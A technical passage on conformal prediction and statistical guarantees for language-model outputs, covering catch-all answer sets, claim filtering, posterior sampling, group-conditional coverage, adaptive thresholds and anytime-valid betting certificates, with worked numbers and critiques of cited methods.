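Noorani and colleagues widen some of the sets by adding a label called "Everything Else", which stands for all the answers the model did not sample. A set with this label always counts as covering the right answer, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The marginal guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains the right answer or this label.

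If the model never samples the right answer for a fraction m of prompts, at least a fraction m − α of the sets must contain the label. For example, if m is 20% and α is 5%, at least 15% of the sets must contain it. A good method stays close to this minimum by adding the label to the sets most likely to be missing the right answer.

Noorani and colleagues find those prompts by estimating the *missing mass*, the total probability of the answers the model could give but has not yet given. They use the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. Suppose ten samples contain one answer six times, another twice and two more once each. The estimate is 2/10, or 20%. They also derive an estimate of how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass. This estimate is twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of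 the number of samples, which here is 2/100, or 2 percentage points. The system keeps sampling until this second estimate falls below a threshold, so it uses more of its sampling budget on prompts where further samples are likely to help.

The final sets come from split conformal prediction with a score of 1 minus the estimated probability for each sampled answer and 2 minus the estimated missing mass for the catch-all label. Sampled answers therefore score at most 1, and the label scores at least 1. If the right answer is missing from the samples for more than a share α of calibration prompts, the calibrated threshold rises above 1. Every set then contains all the answers sampled for its prompt, and the prompts with the highest estimated missing mass also get the catch-all label.

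The coverage guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, but the sets may then be useless. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is 0. If this happens on more than a fraction α of calibration prompts, the threshold reaches 2 and every set contains the catch-all label.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Quach and colleagues' method and its later variant, SCOPE-Gen. They added the catch-all label to both of those methods and gave all three the same average number of samples. The tasks were identifying geometric shapes from drawing commands (250 prompts), school mathematics problems from GSM8K (300) and questions about dates (250). They used half of each set for calibration.

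| Task and target coverage | Method | Coverage achieved | Sets with "Everything Else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | Quach and colleagues | 58% | 40% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% |
| | Noorani and colleagues | 61% | 7% |
| GSM8K, 95% | Quach and colleagues | 93% | 70% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% |
| | Noorani and colleagues | 95% | 16% |
| Dates, 70% | Quach and colleagues | 68% | 32% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% |
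| | Noorani and colleagues | 71% | 25% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison is not quite even. The older methods were not designed to use the label, and Quach and colleagues' high-probability guarantee requires a wider safety margin than a marginal guarantee does, especially with 150 or fewer calibration prompts. Sets that include the label also count as successes, so a 5% miss rate over all GSM8K prompts means a rate of about 6% among the 84% of sets without it.

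### Deleting doubtful claims

A set of candidates is awkward when each answer is several paragraphs long. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed returning a single answer with the doubtful claims removed. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims.
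2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score, and a grader marks it true or false.
3. For each answer, the evaluator records the score of its most confident false claim.
4. The evaluator sorts these n scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before.
5. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold.

If the examples are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1−α the new answer's most confident false claim scores at or below the threshold, so the filter removes all of the answer's false claims. This guarantee is marginal, and it applies to whole answers, so a filtered answer with one false claim among twenty counts as a failure.

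Requiring the whole answer to be free of errors is demanding when the answer is long. If each of ten claims is true with probability 97%, independently of the others, the whole answer is free of errors only 74% of the time. The threshold also depends on the calibration answers whose false claims score highest. Suppose α = 10%, and just over 10% of calibration answers contain a false claim with a score of at least 0.92. The filter then deletes every claim that scores below 0.92, true or false, from every new answer.

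An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. So does a medical answer cut down to "It is best to consult your doctor." As with abstentions, the error rate among the other answers can therefore exceed α. If the filter removes every claim from 40% of answers and α is 10%, up to 16.7% of the remaining answers may contain a false claim.

The guarantee doesn't cover omissions either. If an answer gives the standard dose of a drug and then tells patients with kidney disease to halve it, the filter may keep the first claim and delete the second. The remaining claim is true, but following it could harm a patient with kidney disease.

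Cherian and colleagues measured how much text remains after conformal filtering on MedLFQA, a set of medical questions that call for long answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the claims against reference answers, many of them also written by language models. The target was a 90% chance that a filtered answer contained no unsupported claim, and each of 100 trials used 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions. With Mohri and Hashimoto's *frequency score*, which is higher for claims that recur when the model answers the same question again, the filter kept only 24% of claims on average.

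To keep more text, Cherian and colleagues combined four confidence scores, using separate data to learn the weights that maximise the number of claims that survive calibration. This raised the average share of claims kept to 39%. A system that discards 61% of its claims is still hard to use, and most of the loss occurs because the scores separate true claims from false ones poorly.

Their other remedy is to lower the promised probability for questions where the filter would otherwise delete too much. They set it for each question so that about 70% of the claims should survive. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost the whole answer. Across the dataset, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. The user gets a readable answer with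 an accurate estimate of its reliability, but the method doesn't meet the needs of a buyer who requires a 90% guarantee.

### Sampling whole answers instead of cutting them

Deleting claims can also leave a text that no longer makes sense. A mathematical proof, for example, is incomplete if a step is deleted, and asking a language model to fill the gaps may introduce new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) therefore accepts or rejects whole answers.

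The method scores each claim in an answer by how likely it is to be true if the earlier claims are true, then multiplies the scores. An answer passes if the product reaches a threshold τ, and the system returns one of the passing answers at random. This amounts to sampling from the model's distribution conditional on a high score, which explains "posterior" in the title. Because some prompts may have no passing answer, the system also has an option to abstain. In the experiments, this option has a fixed weight of 10%, and the model's 20 sampled answers share the other 90%.

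These weights determine how often the system abstains. Even on the easiest prompts, where all 20 answers pass, it abstains 10% of the time because the weights are unchanged. If ten pass, their combined weight is 45%, and the chance of abstaining is 10/(10 + 45), or 18%. The chance rises to 69% if only one answer passes and 100% if none do.

For each calibration prompt and each τ, the evaluator computes the chance that the system would return an answer with a false claim. This chance can rise as τ becomes stricter, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace it with the highest value at that τ or any stricter one, as in the previous section, before they apply conformal risk control. This repair failed for the released risk, but it works here because an abstention counts as a loss of zero, not α.

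The method guarantees that the next response contains a false claim with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets. This guarantee applies to a system that draws from a finite batch of samples, as in the experiments. For a system that samples from the exact conditional distribution, the proof covers only the limit of infinitely many samples per prompt.

The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B to write biographies of 682 people and solve 500 mathematics problems. Each of ten splits used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 graded them. This method met its factuality targets, as did Mohri and Hashimoto's filter.

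The filter and posterior sampling differed more in usefulness. On the mathematics problems, the filter produced many incomplete solutions once the target reached 60%, while posterior sampling lost less usefulness. The solutions that posterior sampling gave became more complete as the target rose, because it gave full solutions to problems the model could solve and abstained on others.

For biographies, which method is better depends on how users feel about refusals. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred the new method when abstentions were excluded from the average, but preferred the filter when they were included. The biographies that the new method released were also slightly less likely than the filter's to be entirely free of errors, which is possible because neither method bounds the released risk.

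### How 95% coverage can hide 60%

All of these guarantees average over prompts. Suppose the company's assistant receives 10,000 questions, 500 of them about drug interactions, and the company calibrates its answer sets for 95% coverage.

| Topic | Questions | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 300 | 96.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

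The certificate is correct, but a pharmacist who asks only about drug interactions gets a set without an acceptable answer 40% of the time. This can happen whenever the model is overconfident on a topic, because that topic needs a looser threshold than the rest of the data to include the right answers. Quach and colleagues list the lack of guarantees for particular types of input as a limitation of their method.

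Cherian and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 8,516 short biographies and grouped them by the monthly views of each person's Wikipedia page. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because allowing none would have meant deleting too much text. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with page views, and the filter was less reliable for people the model had probably seen little text about.

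### Why no method can cover every prompt equally

Ideally, coverage would be at least 1−α for each individual prompt x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose two worlds differ only in the right answer to a narrow type of prompt that makes up a share ε of all prompts. A calibration set of n examples contains no such prompt with probability at least 1 − nε. It then looks the same in both worlds, so the method has to return the same sets in both.

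Let y be any answer, however absurd, and imagine a world where y is the right answer to these prompts. The method must include y in its set with probability at least 1 − α in that world, and therefore with probability at least 1 − α − nε in the real one. With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 5% and a type of prompt that occurs once in a million, each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 94.9%. A question with four options would on average get a set as large as if the scores were pure noise. For free text, the set would usually contain nearly every possible answer.

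The argument depends on prompts too rare to appear in the calibration set. It doesn't rule out guarantees for topics with enough calibration examples, or for all prompts if we assume that similar prompts have similar error rates.

### Guarantees for topics named in advance

If the topics don't overlap, the company can calibrate each one separately. Campos and colleagues call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction. In the example, 1,000 calibration questions would include about 50 on drug interactions. For α = 5%, the threshold for this topic would be the 49th smallest of the 50 scores, and the average coverage would be 49/51, or 96.1%. With so few examples, the coverage varies considerably and has a 3.4% chance of being below 90%. The minimum of 19 examples now applies to each topic, so a hundred topics would need at least 1,900 examples, evenly spread.

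A company that can't name the topics can set a stricter overall target. If overall coverage is 99.75%, the misses make up 0.25% of questions. Even if all of them fall on a topic that accounts for 5% of questions, coverage on that topic is still 95%. But every question, including the easy ones, then needs a set large enough for 99.75% coverage.

Cherian and colleagues build on a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that allows topics to overlap. The method starts from the fact that coverage is exactly 1−α for every prompt if and only if

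E[ f(X) · (1{covered} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f of the prompt, where 1{covered} is 1 if the guarantee's event occurs and 0 otherwise. Requiring this for every f is impossible without vacuous sets, so the evaluator names a limited family of functions. If f is 1 for questions about drug interactions and 0 for all others, the equation sets the coverage on that topic to 1−α. Another f can do the same for questions about children, and a question about drug interactions in children then belongs to both groups.

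Gibbs, Cherian and Candès replace the single threshold of split conformal prediction with one that depends on the prompt's features. They fit this threshold by quantile regression, including the new prompt with each possible value of its unknown score so that it is treated the same way as the calibration examples. A small random adjustment makes the coverage exact. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, and each function added to the regression makes the threshold harder to estimate.

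Cherian and colleagues extend the method to claim filtering. They compared filters on the biographies, using 5,890 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The new filter's error rate was close to the intended rate in every popularity group, including pages with fewer than 100 views a month, which made up 1.5% of the data. It did this by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

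The adjustable guarantee from the medical experiment uses the same equation, with groups defined by both topic and promised probability. Among answers on one topic with promised probabilities between 70% and 80%, the share without false claims equals the average promised probability. Users still have to check that their topic was named before calibration, because otherwise it has no guarantee of its own.

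## Holding an average over a stream with adaptive conformal methods

Standard conformal guarantees require calibration examples that are exchangeable with the next case. Exchangeability rarely lasts once an assistant is deployed, because its users, their questions and often the model itself change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops this assumption. It adjusts a threshold after every case and guarantees only that the share of misses over the whole stream will end up near α.

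### The update and its proof

Take the multiple-choice assistant again, with a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when an option fits the question less well. In round t the system returns every option whose score is at most q_t. The company then learns the right answer and records an error e_t, which is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, state the update in terms of the threshold, whereas Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted the nominal coverage level:

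q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

The step size η controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a hit lowers it by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

Let E_T be the sum of e_t − α over T rounds, which is the number of misses beyond the αT that the target allows. Adding up the updates gives

q_{T+1} − q₁ = η · E_T

The excess therefore equals the distance the threshold has moved divided by η. If the threshold started at 0.80 and is at 0.90 after 1,000 questions, the system has missed exactly 60 answers, 10 more than the target allows.

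It remains to show that the threshold cannot move far. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B, and q₁ does too. When the threshold is at B or above, the set contains every option and cannot miss, so the threshold falls. Only a miss raises it, and a miss can happen only below B, so the threshold never exceeds B + η. When it is below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so the threshold rises, and it never drops below −η. It therefore stays within B + η of its starting point, and

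|E_T| ≤ (B + η) / η

The argument only tracks the position of the threshold and uses no probability, so it holds even if an adversary who knows the threshold picks every question.

With B = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 101 excess misses, however long the stream runs. The miss rate can be about 10 percentage points off target after 1,000 rounds and about 1 point off after 10,000. A system with α = 5% could miss 150 of its first 1,000 answers without violating the guarantee.

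A larger step tightens the bound. At η = 0.1, the bound is 11 excess misses, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. But a single miss at a threshold of 0.95 lifts the threshold to 1.045, and the next ten sets contain every option, whatever the questions are. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which small steps react slowly to a shift and large ones make the sets unstable. An engineer cannot settle the step size on held-out data, because the future stream may look nothing like it.

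### A predictor that meets the guarantee and says nothing

At η = 100 the trade-off is extreme. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and α = 5%, it returns to 0.5 every 20 rounds. In the 19 rounds between, it lies far outside the range of the scores, so each set contains either every option or none, yet exactly one set in 20 misses, which matches α.

The company could get the same result without a threshold, a model or any data, by repeatedly returning every option for 19 questions and none for the twentieth. The miss rate is then exactly 5% after every 20 rounds, and the number of misses never differs from its target by more than 0.95, far less than the 101 that the bound allows at η = 0.01. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that such a predictor exists for any α up to 1/2. A buyer who receives a long-run certificate should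 therefore also ask how large the sets were and how often they were empty.

Liang and colleagues propose a measure that exposes the alternating predictor. In each round they take the probability that the set covers the answer, given everything that happened before, and record its distance from 1−α. The *training-conditional regret* is the expected sum of these distances:

regret_T = Σ E | P(Y_t ∈ C_t | past) − (1 − α) |

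For the alternating predictor, the distance is 5 points in 19 of every 20 rounds and 95 points in the other, which averages 9.5 points. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T, even though the long-run miss rate is exactly on target. A low regret does guarantee a good long-run rate, because the average coverage probability differs from 1−α by at most regret_T/T.

This measure makes sense only if each round has a coverage probability, so it needs assumptions that adaptive conformal inference avoids. Liang and colleagues assume that the cases are independent but let their distribution change over time. If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times, the best achievable regret is of order √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. Within a stable stretch, a threshold estimated from k cases has an error of order 1/√k. These errors add up to about √L over a stretch of length L, so N+1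 equal stretches give a total of order √((N+1)T). For 10,000 rounds and three changes, this is 200, or an average error of 2 percentage points per round, ignoring constants. If the distribution drifts gradually, the order is √T + K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where K is the total amount of drift.

Their method attains these rates for scores from a separately trained model. It holds the threshold fixed for a block of rounds, then recalibrates on that block and makes the next one three times as long. Throughout each block, it compares the number of misses in every recent stretch with the expected number, and restarts with short blocks if the difference is too large.

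With α = 5% and the printed constants, the detector in the theorem cannot raise an alarm in the first 9,000 rounds, even if every set misses. Recalibration at the end of each block would still correct the threshold, but later. The theorem establishes the best possible rate of growth, but a company would need a far more sensitive detector.

In online learning, regret also means the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold, and low regret in this sense does not even guarantee that the long-run miss rate approaches the target α. The usual loss for a threshold, the *pinball loss*, is 1−α times the shortfall when the threshold is below the score and α times the excess when it is above. Suppose every score equals S and the system uses the threshold S + 1/√t in round t. With α = 5%, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 10, or 0.001 per round. But the threshold is always above the score,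 so the miss rate stays at 0 instead of approaching 5%.

Liu and colleagues show that low *linearized regret*, a stricter version of regret, does imply coverage. It replaces each difference in loss with the slope of the loss times the difference between the thresholds. From this they derive a method with no step size to tune, based on an algorithm for dividing money between two stocks. In their experiments on predicting numerical quantities, it balanced interval size and coverage better than earlier methods.

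### What a strict long-run rate costs when the data are stable

A company seldom knows in advance whether its stream will shift. If the stream doesn't shift, ordinary split conformal prediction on all past cases would work better than a threshold that moves after every answer. Gui and colleagues ask how much accuracy a system must give up on i.i.d. data to get a guarantee that holds on every sequence.

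They require the miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of α at every T, where κ is a constant. A larger β makes the requirement stricter, and adaptive conformal inference with a constant step satisfies it with β = 1. They measure accuracy against an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and covers with probability exactly 1−α in every round. The *disagreement* is the number of rounds in which the right answer is in the method's set or the ideal predictor's set, but not both.

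The ideal predictor's number of misses varies by chance. At α = 10%, it makes 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, give or take about 30. With κ = 0.5, a requirement with β = 0.3 allows a deviation of 315 misses, which the ideal predictor will practically never reach. With β = 0.7, it allows only 8. Any system that stays within 8 misses of the target must keep overriding a correct threshold to cancel out chance variation.

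The cost of these overrides is of order T^β once β reaches 1/2. Learning the threshold from data already costs √T, with or without a long-run requirement. The smallest disagreement that any method can guarantee is therefore of order

T^max(1/2, β)

The long-run guarantee changes the rate at which disagreement grows only when β exceeds 1/2.

Gui and colleagues attain this rate with a simple rule. The system runs split conformal prediction on all past cases and counts its misses. If one more miss would exceed the allowance, it returns every option. If one more hit would leave too few misses, it returns the empty set. Otherwise it returns the conformal set unchanged. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, the overrides had almost no effect at β = 0.3, while their effect grew roughly like T^0.7 at β = 0.7.

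The table compares the guaranteed distance from the target, in percentage points, with the chance variation of an ideal predictor at α = 5%.

| Rounds | Adaptive, η = 0.01 | Adaptive, η = 0.1 | Override rule, β = 1/2, κ = 1 | Chance variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

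The override rule lets the average deviate from its target by more than four standard deviations at every stream length, so it rarely has to override a well-calibrated predictor. Over 10,000 rounds or more, the adaptive method with η = 0.1 guarantees less variation than chance alone would produce, but it has to adjust its threshold in every round to do so.

With a constant step size, even a small one, the threshold never stops fluctuating. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01 makes the coverage probability vary around 95% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Split conformal prediction with 200 calibration examples has about the same spread, but its spread shrinks as examples accumulate. Decreasing the step size over time helps, but the adaptive method still does worse than the override rule. With steps proportional to t^(β−1), it meets the requirement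 for β, but its disagreement grows like T^((1+β)/2). At β = 1/2 that is T^0.75, compared with T^0.5 for the override rule.

Most buyers object only to too many misses, not too few. Gui and colleagues also allow different upper and lower limits, and the looser limit then determines the rate. A company that drops the lower limit can therefore enforce the upper one as strictly as β = 1 without worsening the √T rate, and its system never has to return an empty set on purpose.

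The override rule is still not a good response to shift. If new questions raise the miss rate of the conformal sets from 5% to 20%, the system uses up its allowance of misses. From then on it returns every option whenever another miss would exceed the allowance, which makes it close to the alternating predictor. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative while the data drift.

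### What the rule controls when a language model can abstain

To apply the adaptive method to free text, the company can let it move the release threshold λ. It counts a loss ℓ_t of 1 for a released failure and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, and updates

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

The system becomes stricter each time it releases a failure. The company has to grade every released output but not the withheld ones, whose loss is 0 by definition.

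The proof still gives an upper limit on released failures, but not a lower one, because releasing everything does not force a failure. Once λ is above the highest possible score, the system withholds everything, so the loss is 0 and λ falls. The number of released failures therefore never exceeds αT by more than (1+η)/η. This limit holds only if λ can rise above the top score. If engineers cap λ at 1 and many outputs score exactly 1, the system keeps releasing them however often they fail.

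This bound applies to the overall released-failure rate, not to the released risk. Suppose the assistant starts to fail on 40% of questions and its confidence score carries no information. The rule can bring the overall rate down to 5% by releasing one answer in eight, but 40% of the released answers are still wrong.

The company could instead update λ only when it releases an answer. The same sum then shows that the number of released failures is at most α times the number of released answers, plus (1+η)/η, which bounds the released risk over the long run. At η = 0.01 and α = 5%, the bound on the released risk is about 15% after 1,000 released answers. But if λ rises above every score, the system stops releasing answers and λ stops updating. Someone then has to lower λ by hand, and each restart can allow up to about 100 more excess failures. A contract that caps the released risk at all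 times needs the anytime-valid methods of the next section.

### Kotte's transfers between datasets

Kotte tested static and adaptive thresholds on language models by calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another. Six models extracted names from news articles for calibration, then from either social media posts or Wikipedia text in deployment. Four models answered trivia questions for calibration, then questions people had typed into Google. The target was a released risk of 10%. When the models answered everything on the new datasets, they failed between 40% and 84% of the time.

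Static thresholds missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. After the move to Google questions, between 39% and 56% of the released answers were wrong. In the two transfers that met the target, the system released almost nothing. A threshold can therefore fail badly on a new dataset, but it is less clear that valid certificates failed. For the Qwen models, which account for 11 of the transfers, Kotte's table lists no certificates at a 10% target on either original dataset.

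Adaptive thresholds also missed the target for released risk in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. A correct adaptive rule would probably have done no better, because if it holds the overall rate at 10% and withholds anything, the released risk is above 10%. The overall rate is more relevant, and it exceeded its target in 11 of 16 transfers at a step size of 0.01.

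However, these runs probably did not test adaptive conformal inference. Kotte's system releases an output if its score is at least λ, but the printed update adds η(α − ℓ_t), which has the opposite sign from the rule above. A released failure then lowers the threshold and lets more outputs through, while an abstention raises it and leads to more abstentions. The threshold therefore runs to one end of its range instead of correcting itself. The appendix does not resolve the matter, since its pseudocode has the same sign, and so does its theorem about the long-run rate, which refers to the "implemented update".

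The theorem's algebra still holds, because the updates add up whatever their sign. But the theorem assumes that the threshold never reaches the end of its range, and with the sign reversed, nothing keeps the threshold from getting there.

The results look more like those of the rule as printed than of one with the sign reversed. At a step size of 0.01, eight of the 16 runs withheld at most 10% of outputs, with failure rates close to those of a system that answers everything, and four withheld more than 90%. The sign could still be a misprint that isn't in the code, since Kotte writes elsewhere that adaptation works by raising abstention.

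The runs with the largest step, η = 0.1, are even harder to explain. The systems withheld 26% of outputs on average, while the models' average failure rate was 57%. Withholding can remove at most 26 points of failures, so released failures must have averaged at least 31% of all outputs. A correct update with that step would have kept them below about 12%, even on a stream of only 500 outputs. The only exception would be if many outputs shared the top score, because Kotte confines the threshold to the range of the scores. Until the sign of the update is settled and the test is rerun, the adaptive result should not count as evidence.

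Kotte's two more favourable tests are open to the same doubt, because a threshold that rose to the top of its range and withheld nearly everything would also produce few violations. In one test, the shift came from splitting datasets in their original order, and static thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations while adaptive ones missed it in 1. In the other, Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common. The static failure rate rose from 8% to 56% of configurations, while the adaptive rate stayed below 12%.

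## Monitoring with bounds that hold at every moment

The hospital's contract in the first section caps flagged answers at 5% of released answers at every point in the stream. An adaptive threshold controls only the long-run average, and a bound from a test sample holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. Anytime-valid methods give bounds that hold at every point if the system never changes, but their guarantees for a changing system depend on assumptions that a buyer could easily overlook.

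### Why recomputing a fixed-sample bound breaks it

Suppose the assistant fails slightly more than 1% of the time. The company recomputes a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every graded answer and issues its certificate as soon as the bound is at most 1%. It can do so after 299 answers with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. The chance that it has issued a false certificate rises from 5.0% by answer 299 to 7.6% by answer 473, 9.3% by answer 628 and 10.7% by answer 773.

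If the company never gives up, the chance keeps growing, and the closer the true failure rate is to 1%, the closer that chance gets to 100%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who checks a p-value continuously will eventually reject a true hypothesis. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, under which the average of n losses with standard deviation σ repeatedly strays from its mean by about σ√(2 ln ln n / n), however long the stream runs. A fixed-sample margin is a constant multiple of σ/√n, and these deviations eventually exceed it because √(2 ln ln n) outgrows any constant. Hultberg and colleagues prove that the usual fixed-size corrections to conformal thresholds fail in this way infinitely often.

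### Betting against the hypothesis that the system is unsafe

The standard remedy is to treat monitoring as gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the risk is at least α. Before each grade arrives, the gambler picks a stake κ, and the grade r then changes the wealth W to

W · (1 + κ(α − r))

An acceptable output (r = 0) raises the wealth a little, and a failure (r = 1) lowers it a lot. The stake may depend on all earlier grades but not on the next one, and it must lie between 0 and 1/(1−α) so that the wealth cannot become negative. If the risk is at least α, then α − r is at most zero on average, so no choice of stakes gives the gambler an expected gain.

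Statisticians call such a wealth process a *test martingale*, or a *test supermartingale* if the gambler may lose on average. An *e-process* is slightly more general, being any non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the user stops, under every distribution the hypothesis allows.

By *Ville's inequality*, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, and let p be the probability that this happens. The expected wealth is then at least p/δ. But it cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so p is at most δ. The company can therefore check the wealth after every answer and certify a risk below α once the wealth reaches 1/δ.

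With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the wealth must reach 20. At κ = 0.5, each acceptable output multiplies it by 1.005, so certification takes 601 outputs without a failure. A failure multiplies the wealth by 0.505, and recovering from it takes about 137 acceptable outputs.

At the largest allowed stake, κ = 1/0.99, each acceptable output multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so 299 in a row are enough to increase it at least 20-fold. The exact binomial bound requires the same number, since (1/0.99)ⁿ ≥ 20 and 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 are the same condition. But a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

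A fixed stake can also be too high for a safe system. At κ = 0.5, an assistant that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 1,900 outputs on average to be certified. At a failure rate of 0.8%, failures reduce the wealth by more than acceptable outputs increase it, so the wealth shrinks towards zero and the assistant will probably never be certified. Practical methods therefore adjust the stake to the failure rate seen so far. Kotte's betting test, which produced 80 of the certificates in the section on release thresholds, does this with stakes capped at 0.5. Because his calibration sets had no natural order, he ran the bets in 22 different orders and required the lowest final wealth to reach 1/δ.

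### Confidence sequences and the log log n cost

A wealth process tests a single value of α. To get a bound at every moment, the company can run one process for each candidate value of the risk and rule out a value once its wealth reaches 1/δ. The values that remain form a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 1−δ, the company never rules out the true risk, however often it checks.

A confidence sequence must be wider than a fixed-sample interval. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no margin that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n) can hold at all sample sizes. The ln ln n term grows slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand examples to 2.6 at a million.

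Hultberg and colleagues apply this to conformal risk control. Their rule picks the smallest setting λ whose average calibration loss is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and α of at most 1/2, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 √( α(1−α) hₙ / n ), where hₙ = 2 ln( log₂(n/m\*) + 1 ) + ln( π²/(6δ) )

Here m\* is the smallest sample size at which the margin is no larger than α, and log₂(n/m\*) + 1 counts how many times the calibration set has doubled since then. The formula gives the k-th doubling a share 6δ/(π²k²) of the error probability, and these shares add up to δ. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of this share, the k-th doubling contributes a term 2 ln k, which produces the ln ln n because k is a logarithm of n.

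Until it has seen m\* examples, the method returns an uninformative set. At δ = 5%, m\* is 138 for α = 5% and 718 for α = 1%. If a company doesn't need thresholds until some larger sample size, it can replace m\* with that size in advance and get smaller margins from then on.

As in the stepwise search of Bates and colleagues, the proof needs no correction for the number of settings. One deviation bound is enough, provided it holds for all n at the smallest setting whose true risk is at most α.

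Hultberg and colleagues also prove that the risk approaches α from below at the best possible rate if the average loss has no large jumps. Language models often produce scores with many ties, which break this condition. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the risk may stay well below α.

The guarantee requires i.i.d. examples and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. It therefore applies to the overall released-failure rate but not to the released risk. It suits a growing log of graded answers from a frozen system, but not a model that changes every week. Hultberg and colleagues extend it to shifted data, but only if the user knows exactly how much more or less likely each example has become.

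### Certifying thresholds while the model changes

In "Active, anytime-valid risk-controlling prediction sets" (2024), Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro used betting to choose thresholds during deployment. According to Hultberg and colleagues, this method runs a separate wealth process for each candidate threshold and can choose which examples to label. Khosravi and Huo object that it controls the loss averaged over all inputs, whereas the hospital's contract concerns only released answers.

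Conformal Selective Acting is meant for a model that an organisation runs itself and keeps fine-tuning on its own data. In each round, the model produces an output with a confidence score, the system releases or withholds it, and an automatic checker then grades it. The method keeps one wealth process for each of 15 thresholds. After each grade, it updates the wealth of every threshold that would have released the output. It certifies a threshold when its wealth reaches 30/δ, which is 600 for δ = 5%, and releases outputs at the loosest certified threshold. The factor of 30 arises because the method splits half of δ evenly across the 15 thresholds, as a Bonferroni correction, and keeps the other half in reserve.

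The checker has to grade withheld outputs too. If it grades only released ones, the method gets no evidence about looser thresholds and can never certify them. A system that starts with no certified threshold would then never release anything. When the checker is expensive, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that grades each output with a known probability π and weights the result by 1/π. The guarantee still holds, but if π is 10%, their bound on the certification time becomes ten times as large.

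The printed rule for setting the stake κ can make certification slow in practice. It sets κ = (α − average loss so far)/(1 − α)². For α = 5% and a model that never fails, κ is only 0.055, and the first certificate takes about 2,300 graded outputs, compared with 260 at a constant stake of 0.5. Khosravi and Huo prove that their certification time has the best possible order, but the proof treats α as a constant, and the slowdown is greatest when α is small. In their tests, they avoided the wait by starting the wealth processes on calibration data.

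### What the theorem for Conformal Selective Acting promises

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1−2δ, that the observed failure rate among released outputs never exceeds α plus a slack that shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of outputs released so far. Khosravi and Huo leave the constants unspecified, but one can work them out from the proof. The table does this for the hospital's 5% cap with δ = 5%, which allows a total error probability of 10%.

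| Released answers | Slack (points) | Failure rate the theorem permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.9 | 23.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 7.1% |

The hospital's contract allows 5% with no slack. Its lawyers could not rely on this theorem for the first thousand answers, the period Khosravi and Huo use to argue against long-run averages.

The theorem also rests on three assumptions:

- The system fixes the model and the score before each grade arrives. An engineer can ensure this by updating the model only between rounds.
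- A stricter threshold never has a higher failure rate. Khosravi and Huo arrange this by recalibrating the score once on held-out data, which cannot guarantee that the order survives later updates to the model.
- The loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter while a certificate is in force, or at most by a declared amount of drift.

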